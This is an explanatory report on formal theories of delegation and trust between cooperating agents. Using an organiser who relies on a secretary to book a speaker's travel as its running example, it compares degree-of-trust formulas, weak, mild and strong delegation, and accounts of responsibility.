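# Degrees of delegation and the relation between trust and control

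## What is delegation, and how does it depend on trust?

In the study of cooperating agents, delegation means that one agent counts on another to carry out part of its plan. An agent is anything that pursues goals by acting, whether a person or a program. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council in Rome, began developing a theory of delegation in the mid-1990s. Their *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help* (1996), a four-page paper for a September 1995 conference in Naples, gave an early version.

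Falcone and Castelfranchi took up delegation because software designers were building programs that would choose how to do a job, look up information as needed and adapt to changes while the user was elsewhere. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes such an agent as looking after its user's interests "remotely", with nobody watching or stepping in. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected these agents to be used mainly where people have no real choice but to delegate, because they lack the local knowledge, expertise or reaction speed the job needs. But they thought the user could never give up control entirely. Most cooperative systems of the time relied on a simple exchange, in which one program made a request and another made a commitment. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) wanted to explain the two attitudes that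 underlie this exchange and link any pair of collaborators, one agent's delegating and the other's adopting.

The theory describes agents by their beliefs, goals and intentions. In a program, these are stored representations of how the world is, how it should be, and which actions the program has selected.

### Task, delegation and adoption

Suppose agent A is organising a conference and needs a speaker in town by Monday evening. A counts on agent B for the travel.

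Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that A delegates both an action (arranging the journey) and a result (the speaker is in town by Monday evening). In their view, whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that will produce it, even without knowing which. They therefore define the object of delegation, which they call the task, as a pair τ = (α, g), where α is the action and g is the goal. A may leave α unspecified. If A only wants the speaker there on time, B can choose a flight or a night train, but B still has to do something. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) still uses this definition and allows the action to be unspecified.

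A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. A's plan for the conference might include booking the hall, printing the programme and meeting the speaker at the station. Arranging the speaker's travel is also a step in that plan, but B does it. If B is the speaker's secretary, who always books her trips, and A knows this and leaves the travel alone, then A has delegated to B even if B has never heard of A, because the definition only requires the relation to exist in A's mind. Other forms of delegation require B to know more and to agree to more.

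Adoption is the counterpart to delegation on B's side. B adopts a goal of A's when B has that goal because A has it, and for as long as A has it. If A cancels the conference and B stops looking for flights on hearing this, B had adopted A's goal. If B keeps looking because B wants to hear the speaker anyway, B was pursuing its own goal, which happened to match A's. Adoption can also be one-sided. B might overhear that the speaker has no ticket and buy one before A has thought about it, which meets a need of A's without being part of any plan A has.

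A delegates to B because A depends on B, in Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms. The dependence is strong if A cannot do the task alone, and weak if A could do it but does better by leaving it to B. In their 2022 article, Falcone and Castelfranchi separate this objective dependence, which holds whether or not anyone has noticed it, from the dependence that A believes in. The two can differ, and A decides whether to delegate based on the believed dependence, while the outcome depends on the facts. For example, A may think that only a professional can get the speaker a visa when A could have done it in an hour, or may turn to a B who has no idea how visas work.

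### The beliefs behind trust

Trust enters because A's plan now rests on something that A will not do itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust the mental counterpart of delegation: it is the attitude toward B that stands behind the act of relying on B. In Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, that attitude has a definite make-up. One agent trusts another about a particular task, in view of a goal that it wants to reach, so an agent with no goals could not trust anybody. The rest consists of beliefs. Four of them apply to any delegate:

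- Competence: B is able to produce the result that A needs.
- Disposition: B will actually do it.
- Dependence: A needs B for the task, or is at least better off relying on B.
- Fulfilment: the goal will come about, in this case thanks to B.

A delegate need not have a mind. A can rely on a railway timetable or a booking script, and disposition then means little more than that the timetable or script will work as usual. When the delegate acts on intentions, A needs some theory of its mind and, on this account, three more beliefs. Willingness is the belief that B has decided and intends to arrange the travel. Persistence is the belief that B's intention is stable and that no competing goal is likely to displace it before Monday. Self-confidence is the belief that B knows it can do the job. A needs this belief because it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself.

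The list mixes slightly different kinds of belief. The beliefs about B's competence and disposition, and the three about B's mind, are judgements of B. The dependence belief is about A's own options, and it fits oddly in an account of trust. If A thinks very highly of B but can book the flight in five minutes and sees no point in asking, A lacks this belief, but we would not normally say that A distrusts B. The fulfilment belief is about the outcome, and A could hold it without knowing who or what will bring that outcome about. An organiser who has never wondered how speakers get to conferences may still be sure that this one will turn up.

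The authors deal with part of this by separating trust *in* B from trust *that* the goal will be achieved. The first covers B's competence and disposition. They call it internal trust, and this report usually calls it strict trust. The second, which they call global trust and this report calls broad trust, also covers everything else that bears on success, such as whether the flights run, whether seats are left, and whether anyone gets in B's way. Someone can trust a delegate completely and think the job impossible, or think the job easy and still not want to leave it to this delegate. A's checks on B also belong to broad trust, since the abstract of *Trust and control*, a companion article from 2000, describes "trust in y" as one component of the global trust that relying on another agent requires.

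Trust comes in degrees because the beliefs behind it can be more or less certain. A may be fairly sure that B is competent but only half convinced that B will remember to book the flights. Delegating is a yes-or-no decision, so on Sunday night A has either left the booking to B or has not. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe this decision in terms of A's mental state. A's goal, its beliefs about B and its preference for getting the result through B make up a "potential for relying on" B. The decision adds two further goals, that B should achieve the task and that A should not do it itself, so A stops looking for flights.

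For any given task, A either counts on B or does not, so A cannot partly delegate it. If A leaves only the return trip to B, A has delegated a smaller task, and if A keeps a refundable ticket in reserve, A has arranged a fallback for the same task. The freedom a delegation gives B, however, does come in degrees.

The psychologist Morton Deutsch reserved the word trust for gambles in which the possible loss is greater than the possible gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone disagree. They accept that a bigger risk calls for more trust, but see no reason to require that the loss exceed the gain, because every plan that might fail takes some trust. Trust varies by degree, but the decision to delegate is yes or no, depending on whether A's trust is enough given what is at stake.

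### Putting a number on trust

To help an agent make that decision, the authors turned the beliefs into a quantity. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems), first proposed a degree of trust built from these mental ingredients. The 2000 paper gives the formula as a product:

DoT(A, B, τ) = DoC(opportunity) × DoC(ability) × DoC(will do)

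DoT is A's degree of trust in B about the task τ, a number between 0 and 1. Each DoC is a degree of credibility, meaning how strongly A believes that B will have the opportunity to do the task, that B is able to do it, and that B will in fact do it. For a delegate with intentions, the last factor splits into two:

DoC(will do) = DoC(intends) × DoC(persists)

In the speaker example, suppose A assigns 0.95 to the opportunity, since flights are running and seats remain, 0.9 to B's ability, and 0.8 to B's actually doing it. A's degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684. Strict trust, which leaves out the opportunity, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The 0.8 might come from near certainty that B means to do it (0.98) and some doubt about whether B will stick with it (0.82). A can also use the product to see where reassurance would help most. Removing every worry about flights would raise the total only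 to 0.72, whereas raising B's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it to about 0.77.

Several of the seven beliefs have no factor of their own. Dependence is missing because it bears on whether A should want B's help at all. Fulfilment is close to being the output of the calculation. Doubts about B's self-confidence presumably enter through ability or intention, though the paper does not specify which. A degree of credibility also combines the probability of the fact with A's trust in the belief about it. If A estimates 0.8 from fifty trips that B has arranged, or marks a glowing report down to 0.8 because it came from B's cousin, the same number goes into the product.

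The paper explicitly makes one large assumption, that the credibility degrees are independent of one another. If they are, and if we read them as plain probabilities, their product is the probability that all three conditions hold. With degrees of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, that product is 0.684, which is nearer the bottom of the range possible without independence. The probability could be as low as 0.65, if the failures never overlap, or as high as 0.80, if opportunity and ability fail only in cases where B would not have acted anyway.

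How much this matters depends on whether the factors are linked, and Castelfranchi and Falcone give a reason to think they are. A few paragraphs before the formula, they observe that trusting B includes trusting B to spot opportunities, use them and create new ones. A capable B who finds the Monday flight full will look at the train, so B's ability improves the opportunity. If A thinks a competent B has a 0.99 chance of finding some way to travel, the calculation becomes 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.71. That is a small change, but it could be larger for tasks where the circumstances are bad and success depends on how well the delegate copes with them. The factors are even harder to separate in their 2022 article, because its "degree of ability" is the probability of success given the agent's characteristics *and* the context. Multiplying that figure by a separate one for opportunity would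 count the circumstances twice.

The product is probably best taken as a first approximation, and the group has more or less treated it as one. In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues keep the three ingredients, as beliefs that the delegate can do the task, that it will do it, and that external factors help or hinder. They also keep a single degree of trust that must exceed a threshold. In their simulated agents, however, they compute this degree with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted links of influence, rather than by simple multiplication.

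They also consider where A gets the numbers for the formula. Past dealings and other people's recommendations are two sources, but their own interest is in a third, reasoning from categories, which A can use even if it has never dealt with B. If B has the visible marks of a professional travel agent, A can credit B with the skills travel agents usually have. This gives A only a rough starting estimate. In their medical simulations, for example, a dentist's manual skill can be anywhere from 40 to 100 on the model's scale, depending on how good the dentist is.

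### Is trust just a probability?

The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that in commerce "trust" adds nothing to the calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that he would be right to drop the word if trust were only a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1. But they argue that what the probability is based on also affects what a sensible agent does next.

They illustrate the first half of this with an anxious father whose daughter will be walked home by a boy from his son's school. The father asks his son what the boy is like, how he was brought up and whether he is decent, not how probable an assault is. He would not ask about the colour of the boy's car. A theory that takes the probability as given cannot explain why some facts affect it and others do not.

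The speaker's travel illustrates the second half of the argument. If two of A's estimates were swapped, giving 0.8 for the opportunity (there is talk of an airport strike) and 0.95 for B's doing it, the degree of trust would still be 0.684, but strict trust would rise from 0.72 to 0.855. In the original case, A should try to motivate B, perhaps by making clear how much depends on Monday evening. With a possible strike, a more eager B would hardly help, and A would do better to move the trip to Sunday or find a train. This part of the argument seems right, and the formula supports it as long as A keeps the separate factors after multiplying them. But a defender of Williamson could accept this and say that A simply has several probabilities instead of one.

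The 2000 paper also makes a stronger claim, that an agent may delegate in one of these cases and refuse in the other, even though the overall odds are identical. It suggests that some people will accept a risk that comes from the circumstances but not an equal risk that comes from the person, or the other way round. That would be a difference between trusting and calculating odds, but it is a claim about how people behave, and the paper supports it with imagined remarks and no experiment. The product formula alone cannot produce the effect, since it gives 0.684 in both cases. The effect would require a further rule that applies to each factor separately, such as refusing any delegate whose willingness falls below a set level, however good the flights are.

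## How do weak, mild and strong delegation differ?

Castelfranchi and Falcone grade delegation by what passes between A, who delegates, and B, who acts. In weak delegation nothing passes between them, in mild delegation A influences B, and in strong delegation B accepts A's request. By their definition, an event organiser can delegate travel arrangements to a speaker's secretary who books the speaker's trips but has never heard of the organiser. Most people would call it delegation only if somebody had asked.

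### Weak delegation

A delegation is weak when A exploits something that B is going to do anyway, with no agreement, no request and no influence. Falcone and Castelfranchi defined it in 1999 by six conditions. With A as the organiser and B as the secretary, they come to this:

- Goal: A wants the speaker in town by Monday evening.
- Power: A believes that there is another agent, B, who is able to bring this about.
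- Expectation: A believes that B will do it in time. If B has a mind, A also believes that B intends to.
- Preference: A prefers to get the result through B.
- Reliance: getting the result through B is now itself one of A's goals.
- Abstention: A has the goal of not arranging the travel itself.

In the technical sense used here, A prefers to go through B when A believes that it depends on B, either for the task itself or for a larger goal that the task serves. An organiser who could book a flight in five minutes may still prefer to delegate the booking in this sense, if doing it would use up five minutes of the last hour left to get the programme to the printer.

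An agent could meet the first four conditions and still buy the speaker a ticket. That agent would have predicted B's behaviour without relying on it. A's choice to leave the travel alone also depends on relying on B. If A hears on Friday that B is off sick, A gives up the goal of getting the speaker there through B, and with it the goal of leaving the travel alone. A then starts looking at flights.

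All six conditions are about A's mind, so the delegation exists even when A's beliefs about B are false. Suppose the conference has two organisers, and each stays at home on Monday evening because each thinks the other will meet the speaker at the station. Each has weakly delegated the job to the other, but nobody meets the speaker.

B can change its plans without wronging A, since B never agreed to do anything for A or led A to expect anything. B also cannot warn A of a change, because B does not know that anyone is relying on it, so A will learn of a change only by checking. A is equally free to switch to a train booking of its own without telling B.

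*A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, a paper by Andrighetto, Tummolini, Castelfranchi and colleagues on how conventions come to bind people who have never spoken to each other, gives the example of a gazelle that can wander safely around a lion that is not hungry. The lion has not consented to this, so the gazelle should stay ready to run. The paper uses "rely" more strictly than Falcone and Castelfranchi do. It says the gazelle may exploit the lion's loss of interest but should not rely on it, whereas Falcone and Castelfranchi would say the gazelle is relying weakly on the lion. Their advice to the gazelle would be the same.

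### Mild delegation

The 1999 paper has only two forms of delegation. Weak delegation excludes any influence on B, and the other form requires a request that B accepts, so much ordinary behaviour fits neither. Other work by the same authors fills this gap with a third form, mild delegation, in which A induces the behaviour it means to rely on without making a request that B accepts.

Suppose A knows that B books the speaker's trips as soon as the dates are firm, but tends to book late otherwise. A publishes the conference timetable three weeks early, and B sees it and books. A partly caused the booking, even though A didn't ask for it and B didn't agree to anything.

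Weak delegation requires A to believe that B would book unprompted, whereas mild delegation requires A to believe that B will book if the timetable is out. A therefore needs some idea of what prompts B to act. If the delegate is mindless, A may need to know very little. Someone who walks towards an automatic door only has to know that it opens when approached. If B is a secretary, A needs a view about which facts B pays attention to and how B responds to them.

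In mild delegation, A also takes on a new kind of goal. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* bases weak social action on beliefs about other agents' minds, and strong social action on goals about their minds and actions. By that test, the important difference is between weak and mild delegation. An organiser who waits for B to book only has a belief about B's intentions, whereas one who publishes the timetable to get B to book wants B to form an intention. Asking B to book, as in strong delegation, is a more open way of pursuing the same kind of goal.

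A can keep the influence hidden. B may think that the timetable came out early because the organisers are efficient. This does no harm, since the timetable is accurate and B would have the same reason to book after learning why A had hurried. But suppose A had started a rumour that the flights were nearly full when half the seats were empty. This would also be mild delegation, because A influences B without request or agreement, so the definition covers both honest and dishonest influence. A rough way to distinguish them is to ask whether B would still act after learning what A was doing. The answer matters to A practically as well as morally, because a delegate who discovers a trick may stop when A has made no other arrangements.

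Coercion is the extreme case of influence. Andrighetto and colleagues hold that trusting someone means counting on that person's own reasons for acting. Someone who forces another to hand over his belongings can rely on the fact that he will, but cannot trust him to. On this view, A can influence B and still trust B, as long as the influence works by giving B reasons that B can weigh.

If B sees the timetable and does not book, A seems to have no claim against B, since B has confirmed nothing. A may even have a duty to B. Andrighetto and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Judith Thomson the thesis that whoever invites another person to rely on the truth of something gives that person a claim to its being true, if the invitation is accepted. A published timetable looks very like such an invitation. If B buys a non-refundable ticket because of it and A then moves the talk to Wednesday,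 B has a complaint against A.

### Strong delegation

Strong delegation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi called strict delegation in 1999, is based on an explicit agreement. Agent A asks or orders agent B to do a task, and B takes it on in response. Each knows of the other's part and accepts it, often after some negotiation. Delegation and adoption can each exist in only one agent's mind, but in strong delegation they form a single relation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi also call a contract.

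They describe the relation in two stages. Four conditions hold before the request: A has the goal, A believes that B has the power to achieve it, A prefers to get it through B, and B believes in its own power. These conditions do not include A's expectation that B *will* do it, which weak delegation requires from the start. A often asks because it does not expect B to act unasked, and B's answer supplies the expectation. An organiser may therefore sensibly ask a secretary for something it would be foolish to expect without asking.

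After the agreement, ten propositions become mutual beliefs. A and B both believe them, each believes that the other does, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. The first four are the conditions that held before the request. Three more, which also appear in weak delegation, are that A believes B will do the task in time, has the goal of getting it done through B, and has the goal of not doing it itself. The last three are that B is socially committed to A to achieve the task for A, believes that A wants it achieved, and intends to achieve it for A.

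Because A and B mutually believe that A will abstain, B knows that A has stopped looking for flights, and therefore that nobody else is likely to step in if B fails. The secretary in the weak case did not know that anything depended on the booking. After the agreement, B knows whom to warn and what problems a late change of plan would cause.

If B was going to book the trip anyway, A's request may not change the flight, the fare or the date, but it does change B's obligations to A. Falcone and Castelfranchi list the social commitment among their conditions, but their definition does not spell out its content. Andrighetto and colleagues offer an account that fits. When one agent intentionally leads another to rely on something, or actively confirms that the other may rely on it, the other acquires a right to reliability. B must warn A if the travel is not going to happen. If it is too late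 for a warning to help, B must get the speaker there anyway or compensate A for the losses, which are chiefly the alternatives A gave up, such as a cheap seat that was still on sale a week ago.

A request and its acceptance are enough for all of this, without a formal promise, but the duty they create is weaker than a promise. B needs A's consent to get out of a promise, whereas a timely warning can be enough under a simple agreement, provided A has not already lost a valuable alternative. An email on the Thursday before may release B, but a phone call at noon on Monday is too late. If B had promised, even Thursday's email would only have been a request to be released.

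A takes on obligations as well. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that the agent who consents relies on the other agent really wanting what it asked for, and may have passed up opportunities as a result. If B has kept the speaker's Monday free and turned down another invitation for her, an organiser who cancels the conference owes B prompt notice. In weak delegation, A could have dropped the plan without telling B.

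Castelfranchi's *What is Goal-Delegation* defines the stronger forms of delegation as those in which A actively assigns part of its plan to B, through authority, exchange, a cooperative agreement or a request for help. B's acceptance need not be enthusiastic. The definition also includes a weak form, in which B may be unaware of the delegation, and distinguishes both from the narrower institutional sense, in which the delegator also hands over resources and responsibility. Some writers would not call the weak form delegation. Longin and Nguyen's *Delegation as a communicative act* treats reliance as necessary but not sufficient for delegation.

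Being asked may also change what B does. Some game-theoretic definitions of trust assume that relying on people gives them a selfish reason to let you down. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that it may equally give them a reason not to, because it offers a chance to show what they can do or to cooperate on a common goal. Only a delegate who knows that somebody is relying on it can respond in either way, which rules out the secretary who has never heard of A.

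The difference also affects A's degree of trust. In the earlier example, A put B's intention at 0.98 and its persistence at 0.82, which gave an overall degree of trust of about 0.68. If B's acceptance of a request led A to raise the persistence figure to 0.95, the total would be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95, or roughly 0.80. These figures are invented, and an agreement with a secretary known for breaking agreements would add much less. A refusal would also be useful, because A would know in time to look elsewhere.

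| | Weak | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's travel | B would book it anyway | A publishes the timetable early so that B books | A asks B to book and B accepts |
| Does B know that A relies on it? | It need not | It need not, and A may hide the influence | Yes, and each knows that the other knows |
| Does A influence B? | No | Yes, through B's beliefs or circumstances | Yes, openly, by a request or order |
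| Has B agreed? | No | No | Yes |
| What must A believe beforehand? | B can do it and will do it unprompted | B can do it and will do it if prompted in this way | B can do it; the belief that B will may come only with B's acceptance |
| What may A claim if B fails? | Nothing | Nothing, unless B has confirmed that A may count on it | A warning in time, or else performance or compensation |

The strength of a delegation is only one factor in how free B is. *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) lists three others: how open the delegation is, whether B may reopen negotiations, and how much and what kind of control there is. Strength does not determine these other factors. For example, a firm agreement to arrange a trip can specify the flight or let B choose the route.

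### When B notices and says nothing

There are several cases between B knowing nothing and B having agreed. Suppose B learns from a colleague that A is counting on the booking, and says nothing. According to Andrighetto and colleagues, whether B now owes A anything depends on what each knows about what the other knows.

In their example, Alice needs Bob's car on Monday and believes that he will not be using it. Suppose someone else told her so, and Bob knows that she is relying on it, but she does not know that he knows. If the belief is false, Bob should at most warn her, and only out of "sheer altruism". If Bob nods when the subject comes up, he has confirmed her belief, even though he did nothing to create it. He then owes her a warning or, if it is too late for that, the car or compensation. He can avoid this obligation by telling her that he is not confirming anything. If Alice has booked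 a taxi as a precaution and Bob knows it, he does not even owe her a warning, because she has given up nothing on his account. Similarly, an organiser who quietly holds a spare ticket for the speaker is safer but has less reason to complain.

The hard case is the one in which everything is out in the open and Bob still does not speak. Alice wants the car, she believes he never drives on Mondays, she plans on it, and all this is common knowledge between them. On Monday morning he takes the car. Andrighetto and colleagues first ask what his silence was worth as evidence. By Bayes' theorem, her odds that he will leave the car change like this:

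odds after his silence = odds before it × (chance of silence if he will leave the car ÷ chance of silence if he will take it)

B's silence supports A's belief that B will act only if silence is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose B is a secretary and A starts out 80 per cent sure that B will make a booking, which is odds of 4 to 1. If B is going to book, B has no reason to get in touch, so the probability of silence is, say, 0.95. If B is not going to book but knows that A is counting on it and wishes A no harm, B would probably speak up, so the probability of silence is perhaps 0.2. Silence then raises the odds to 4 × 0.95/0.2, or 19 to 1, and A is 95 per cent sure. In weak delegation, B has no idea that A is relying on the booking, so B is equally likely to be silent in either case and A remains 80 per cent sure. Similarly, silence from a booking program is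 reassuring if the program sends a message when a booking fails, but not if it simply stops running.

Real people seldom know these probabilities. Andrighetto and colleagues therefore draw on a well-known psychological finding, that people tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. Alice will take Bob's silence as a yes, and more firmly each time she checks. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that if neither party is hostile, this reading is the obvious one for both. Bob reasons the same way, so he can hardly deny that his silence confirmed her belief. He has therefore actively allowed her to rely on him, and he has the same duty as if he had nodded. The researchers also conclude that she has his tacit consent, and hence a real agreement, without any communication.

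A's growing certainty is the least convincing part. Several silences are strong evidence only if each one gives A a new chance to hear bad news. If B forgot about A on Thursday, B has probably still forgotten on Sunday, so Sunday's silence adds almost no evidence. The bias explains why A feels surer, but it isn't yet a reason to hold B responsible for that certainty.

The appeal to non-hostility is more promising, but it applies more widely than they take it to. They count people as hostile merely for lacking the desire that the other escape a loss. By that standard, the Bob who knows of Alice's plan and lets her walk into trouble because she does not know that he knows is also hostile, and warning her would be more than altruism. Common knowledge does make a difference, though perhaps not for the reason they give. It gives A grounds to treat silence as an answer, and B knows this. A duty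 to warn follows fairly easily from that, but it is harder to see why B should have to deliver the speaker, or pay for a late fare, when all B did was fail to reply.

Letting silence bind people is somewhat dangerous, because A could then create obligations at will. An organiser might tell half a dozen acquaintances that it is counting on them and treat everyone who does not object as a contractor. The account limits this danger, since B can escape the obligation by saying that it confirms nothing, and a warning in good time discharges the duty. B must still say something, which is a small burden when answering one organiser but a larger one for a secretary who receives forty such announcements a week.

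Mild delegation can also turn into strong delegation without anyone speaking. Andrighetto and colleagues observe that people can communicate through practical actions if they mean others to understand them. For example, you can let someone know you want to drive by taking his car keys while he is watching. Similarly, if A sends the early timetable straight to B, the secretary, both understand why, and B sends back the itinerary, A has in effect asked B to book the trip. Andrighetto and colleagues call this an implicit agreement. If A had instead put the timetable on a public website, and B had booked because the dates had finally appeared, A would only have influenced B.

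## Does delegation require passing on responsibility?

In an organisation, delegating a job usually means making somebody else answerable for it. By that standard, an organiser who relies on a secretary to make a booking out of habit, without asking, has delegated nothing, even if a lot depends on it. Several logicians build this idea into their definitions, so that A delegates to B only through an act, normally a request or an order, that changes what B must or may do.

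### Responsibility for actions and results

In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed (2009) distinguish T(B, α), which means that agent B is responsible for executing the action α, from S(B, g), which means that B is responsible for achieving the result g. Neither formula specifies what B itself does. If α is booking the flight, B can make T(B, α) true by booking it or by telling an assistant to.

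Castelfranchi and Falcone always pair an action with a result, whereas Norman and Reed let an agent delegate either one alone. For example, an organiser can delegate only an action by asking the secretary to ring the airline at nine without saying why.

In this logic, responsibility implies success:

S(B, g) → g

If the speaker never arrives, nobody was responsible, in this sense, for getting her there. Responsibility here is closer to credit than to blame, so Norman and Reed account for failure with a social commitment, which B owes to A from the moment of the request.

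To describe delegation, they put one formula inside another. S(A, T(B, α)) means that A is responsible for B's being responsible for the booking, and it has two consequences:

S(A, T(B, α)) → T(B, α)

S(A, T(B, α)) → T(A, α)

B's responsibility follows from the success axiom. A's responsibility requires a further axiom, which Norman and Reed take from the logician Brian Chellas. He based it on the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. Once B has booked the flight at A's request, both are responsible for the booking.

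### What the request does

Suppose the conference committee expects A to get the speaker's travel booked. On Norman and Reed's account, A can meet that duty through B in five steps:

1. A intends to be responsible for the booking but has no time to make it.
2. A asks or tells B to take responsibility for it. In the right setting, for instance where both recognise A's authority, this gives B a social commitment to A.
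3. B adopts a plan that will satisfy the request and keeps to it.
4. B books the flight. A rule of inference then makes A responsible for B's responsibility.
5. By the legal maxim, A is responsible for the booking, as A intended.

The third step comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who distinguished a request that merely comes true from one that the hearer satisfies wholeheartedly. If the speaker's mother happens to buy the ticket, the speaker has her seat, but the hearer has not wholeheartedly satisfied the request.

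B's commitment adds to A's duty without reducing it, although Norman and Reed call this process a transfer of responsibility. If B forgets, the last two steps never happen. B has then broken a commitment to A, and A has still not done what the committee expected.

Obedience may even move responsibility the other way. The philosopher David Owens argues in *What is the problem with authority* that when a subordinate obeys a binding command, responsibility for compliance passes to the superior. This need not conflict with Norman and Reed, because B can be responsible to A for making the booking while A is responsible to everyone else for having ordered it.

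Norman and Reed do limit A's responsibility. In their example, a psychiatric consultant releases a patient, who then goes home and murders his family. Their axioms make the consultant responsible for the *possibility* of the murders. A stronger axiom would allow the consultant to be responsible for the murders themselves, but they advise against adopting it in general. They reason that a court might find the consultant negligent but would hardly convict the consultant of murder.

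### Delegation as a speech act

Longin and Nguyen think it too simple to reduce delegation to the creation of an obligation, and they want to describe the delegator's state of mind as well. They draw on speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking. In that theory, an act such as promising has success conditions, which must hold for the speaker to perform it properly. Longin and Nguyen propose these conditions for delegation by request:

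- A intends that B will do the action, so that A reaches its goal.
- A thinks it possible that B will do it.
- A intends to let B know that A is relying on this.
- A intends to let B know that B now has permission to do it.
- A has the power and authority to give that permission.
- Until now, B did not have permission.

When a car owner asks a mechanic to repair the car, the mechanic gains permission to work on the engine but may refuse. Delegation by order creates an obligation instead. When a company president sends an employee to meet journalists, the employee acquires a new duty and cannot refuse it.

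Longin and Nguyen then translate the conditions into a formal logic, where they can leave out the one about possibility because it follows from the rest. If A delegates to B, A has chosen that B should act. By one of their axioms, a rational agent cannot choose what it believes will not happen. So A does not believe that B will fail to act, which in this logic means that A thinks B's action possible.

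This is a weak requirement. An organiser can meet it with no idea whether the secretary will make the booking, whereas strong delegation in Falcone and Castelfranchi requires A to believe that B will do the task in time. Longin and Nguyen's definition also leaves out B's answer, so A has delegated by making the request in the right circumstances, even if B then refuses. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a refusal means that there was no strong delegation.

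### One booking, several verdicts

*Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, 2007), which Castelfranchi himself co-wrote, presents a logic that defines delegation entirely by what A believes and prefers, without responsibility. In passive delegation, A wants the result through B and thinks that B may produce it whatever A does now. In active delegation, A believes that B will not produce it unless A intervenes, and does not believe that the result will come about regardless of B. The paper proves that active delegation entails A's intention that B should bring about the result, and that passive delegation excludes this intention.

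Applied to the speaker's travel, the four accounts give these verdicts:

| | Castelfranchi and Falcone | Lorini and colleagues | Norman and Reed | Longin and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B would book anyway, and A leaves it to B | Weak delegation | Passive delegation | No delegation, since A has made nobody responsible | Reliance only |
| A publishes the timetable early so that B books | Mild delegation | Active delegation | B has no commitment to A; A is at most responsible for making the booking possible | Reliance only |
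| A asks B to book, and B accepts | Strong delegation | Active delegation if A believes that B would not have booked unasked; otherwise passive | Delegation | Delegation only if B needed A's permission or had no duty to book |

The bottom row is surprising. A secretary who always books the speaker's trips already has the speaker's permission to do so, and probably a duty. The organiser had no authority to give or withhold that permission, so by Longin and Nguyen's conditions, an organiser who asks the secretary to book a trip and gets a yes has not delegated the booking. The conditions would hold if the organiser had asked the secretary to charge the flight to the conference's account, because only the organiser could allow that. Their definition fits lending a power better than sharing work.

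Lorini and colleagues classify delegation by whether the organiser needs to influence the secretary, so the secretary's agreement makes no difference to the classification. An organiser who asks out of politeness, thinking that the secretary may well book anyway, delegates passively, just like one who never asks.

### Is institutional delegation a special case?

Castelfranchi answers the rival definitions by calling his own notion "more basic and broader". An institutional delegator hands over resources and responsibility and also empowers B, which means giving B's acts an effect they would otherwise lack. For example, shared rules can make B's signature count as the conference's, so that the conference must pay for a hotel that only B has chosen.

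A good argument for the broad notion is that A can delegate to things that cannot be responsible for anything. Nobody can demand an explanation or compensation from a booking script, so if delegation required B to become responsible, giving the script a task would not be delegation. Conte and Paolucci (2004), in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, suggest that an artificial agent's designer or user may have to answer for its effects on others.

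Delegation does not require handing over resources either. Norman and Reed criticise another logic, by Pacheco and Santos, in which the delegator must transfer every resource that the task requires. This requirement assumes that A knows what B will need. An organiser who asks B only to get the speaker to town by Monday may not know whether B will need a credit card or a car.

It is less clear that every institutional delegation contains the basic one. Castelfranchi and Falcone require A to believe that B can do the task, but Norman and Reed observe that a teacher may reasonably delegate a task to students whom the teacher believes incapable of completing it. Castelfranchi and Falcone could reply that the real task is to learn by trying, which the students can do. That reply seems fair, but it would not cover a director who is required by company rules to give a deputy the power to sign contracts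 during the director's holiday, and who hopes the deputy will sign none. The deputy has received a power and some responsibility, but none of the director's plans depends on the deputy using them. Most organisations would call this delegation, but it doesn't meet Castelfranchi's definition, so institutional delegation is a special case of basic delegation only if we set such examples aside.

### Who loses, and who has to answer

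The broad notion better explains what A stands to lose. Conte and Paolucci list three losses for a delegator whose delegate fails. A has wasted the effort of finding and engaging the delegate, given up other ways of getting the job done, and damaged both the goal itself and any further goals that depended on it. Suppose the organiser passed up a €120 seat that now costs €400, and has paid €1,500 for a hall. A weak delegator never had to engage anybody, but still has to pay the extra €280, may waste the hall, and can't claim the money from anyone.

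Longin and Nguyen could describe the weak delegator as merely relying on the secretary, but for them relying on B amounts to choosing that B should act. An organiser who hopes that the secretary will book and buys a ticket anyway therefore also relies on her, despite having very little to lose. The weak delegator is exposed by deciding not to book, which Falcone and Castelfranchi include among the conditions of weak delegation and Longin and Nguyen leave out.

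The accounts of responsibility cover blame and redress more fully. For Conte and Paolucci, an agent is responsible for a task when it has an obligation to another agent, through a role or a specific commitment, and the other agent counts on it to fulfil that obligation. If the delegate fails, it must explain why, repair the consequences if possible, and perhaps accept a punishment. Its responsibility extends only as far as the task it took on. A colleague who agrees to send a fax should check that the machine reports every page as sent, but need not ring the recipient to ask whether the pages are legible unless she agreed to that too.

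Not all responsibility comes from a task, though. Conte and Paolucci also hold agents responsible for harms they had the power to prevent, whether or not they caused them. A secretary who overhears that the organiser is counting on a flight she knows is cancelled could save the organiser's money with one phone call. Andrighetto and colleagues would treat the call as altruism, but by Conte and Paolucci's definition she is responsible for the loss if she stays silent. Their definition looks too broad, since most of us could prevent many losses that are none of our business. Conte and Paolucci do allow for extenuating factors, but they leave open how to measure degrees of responsibility.

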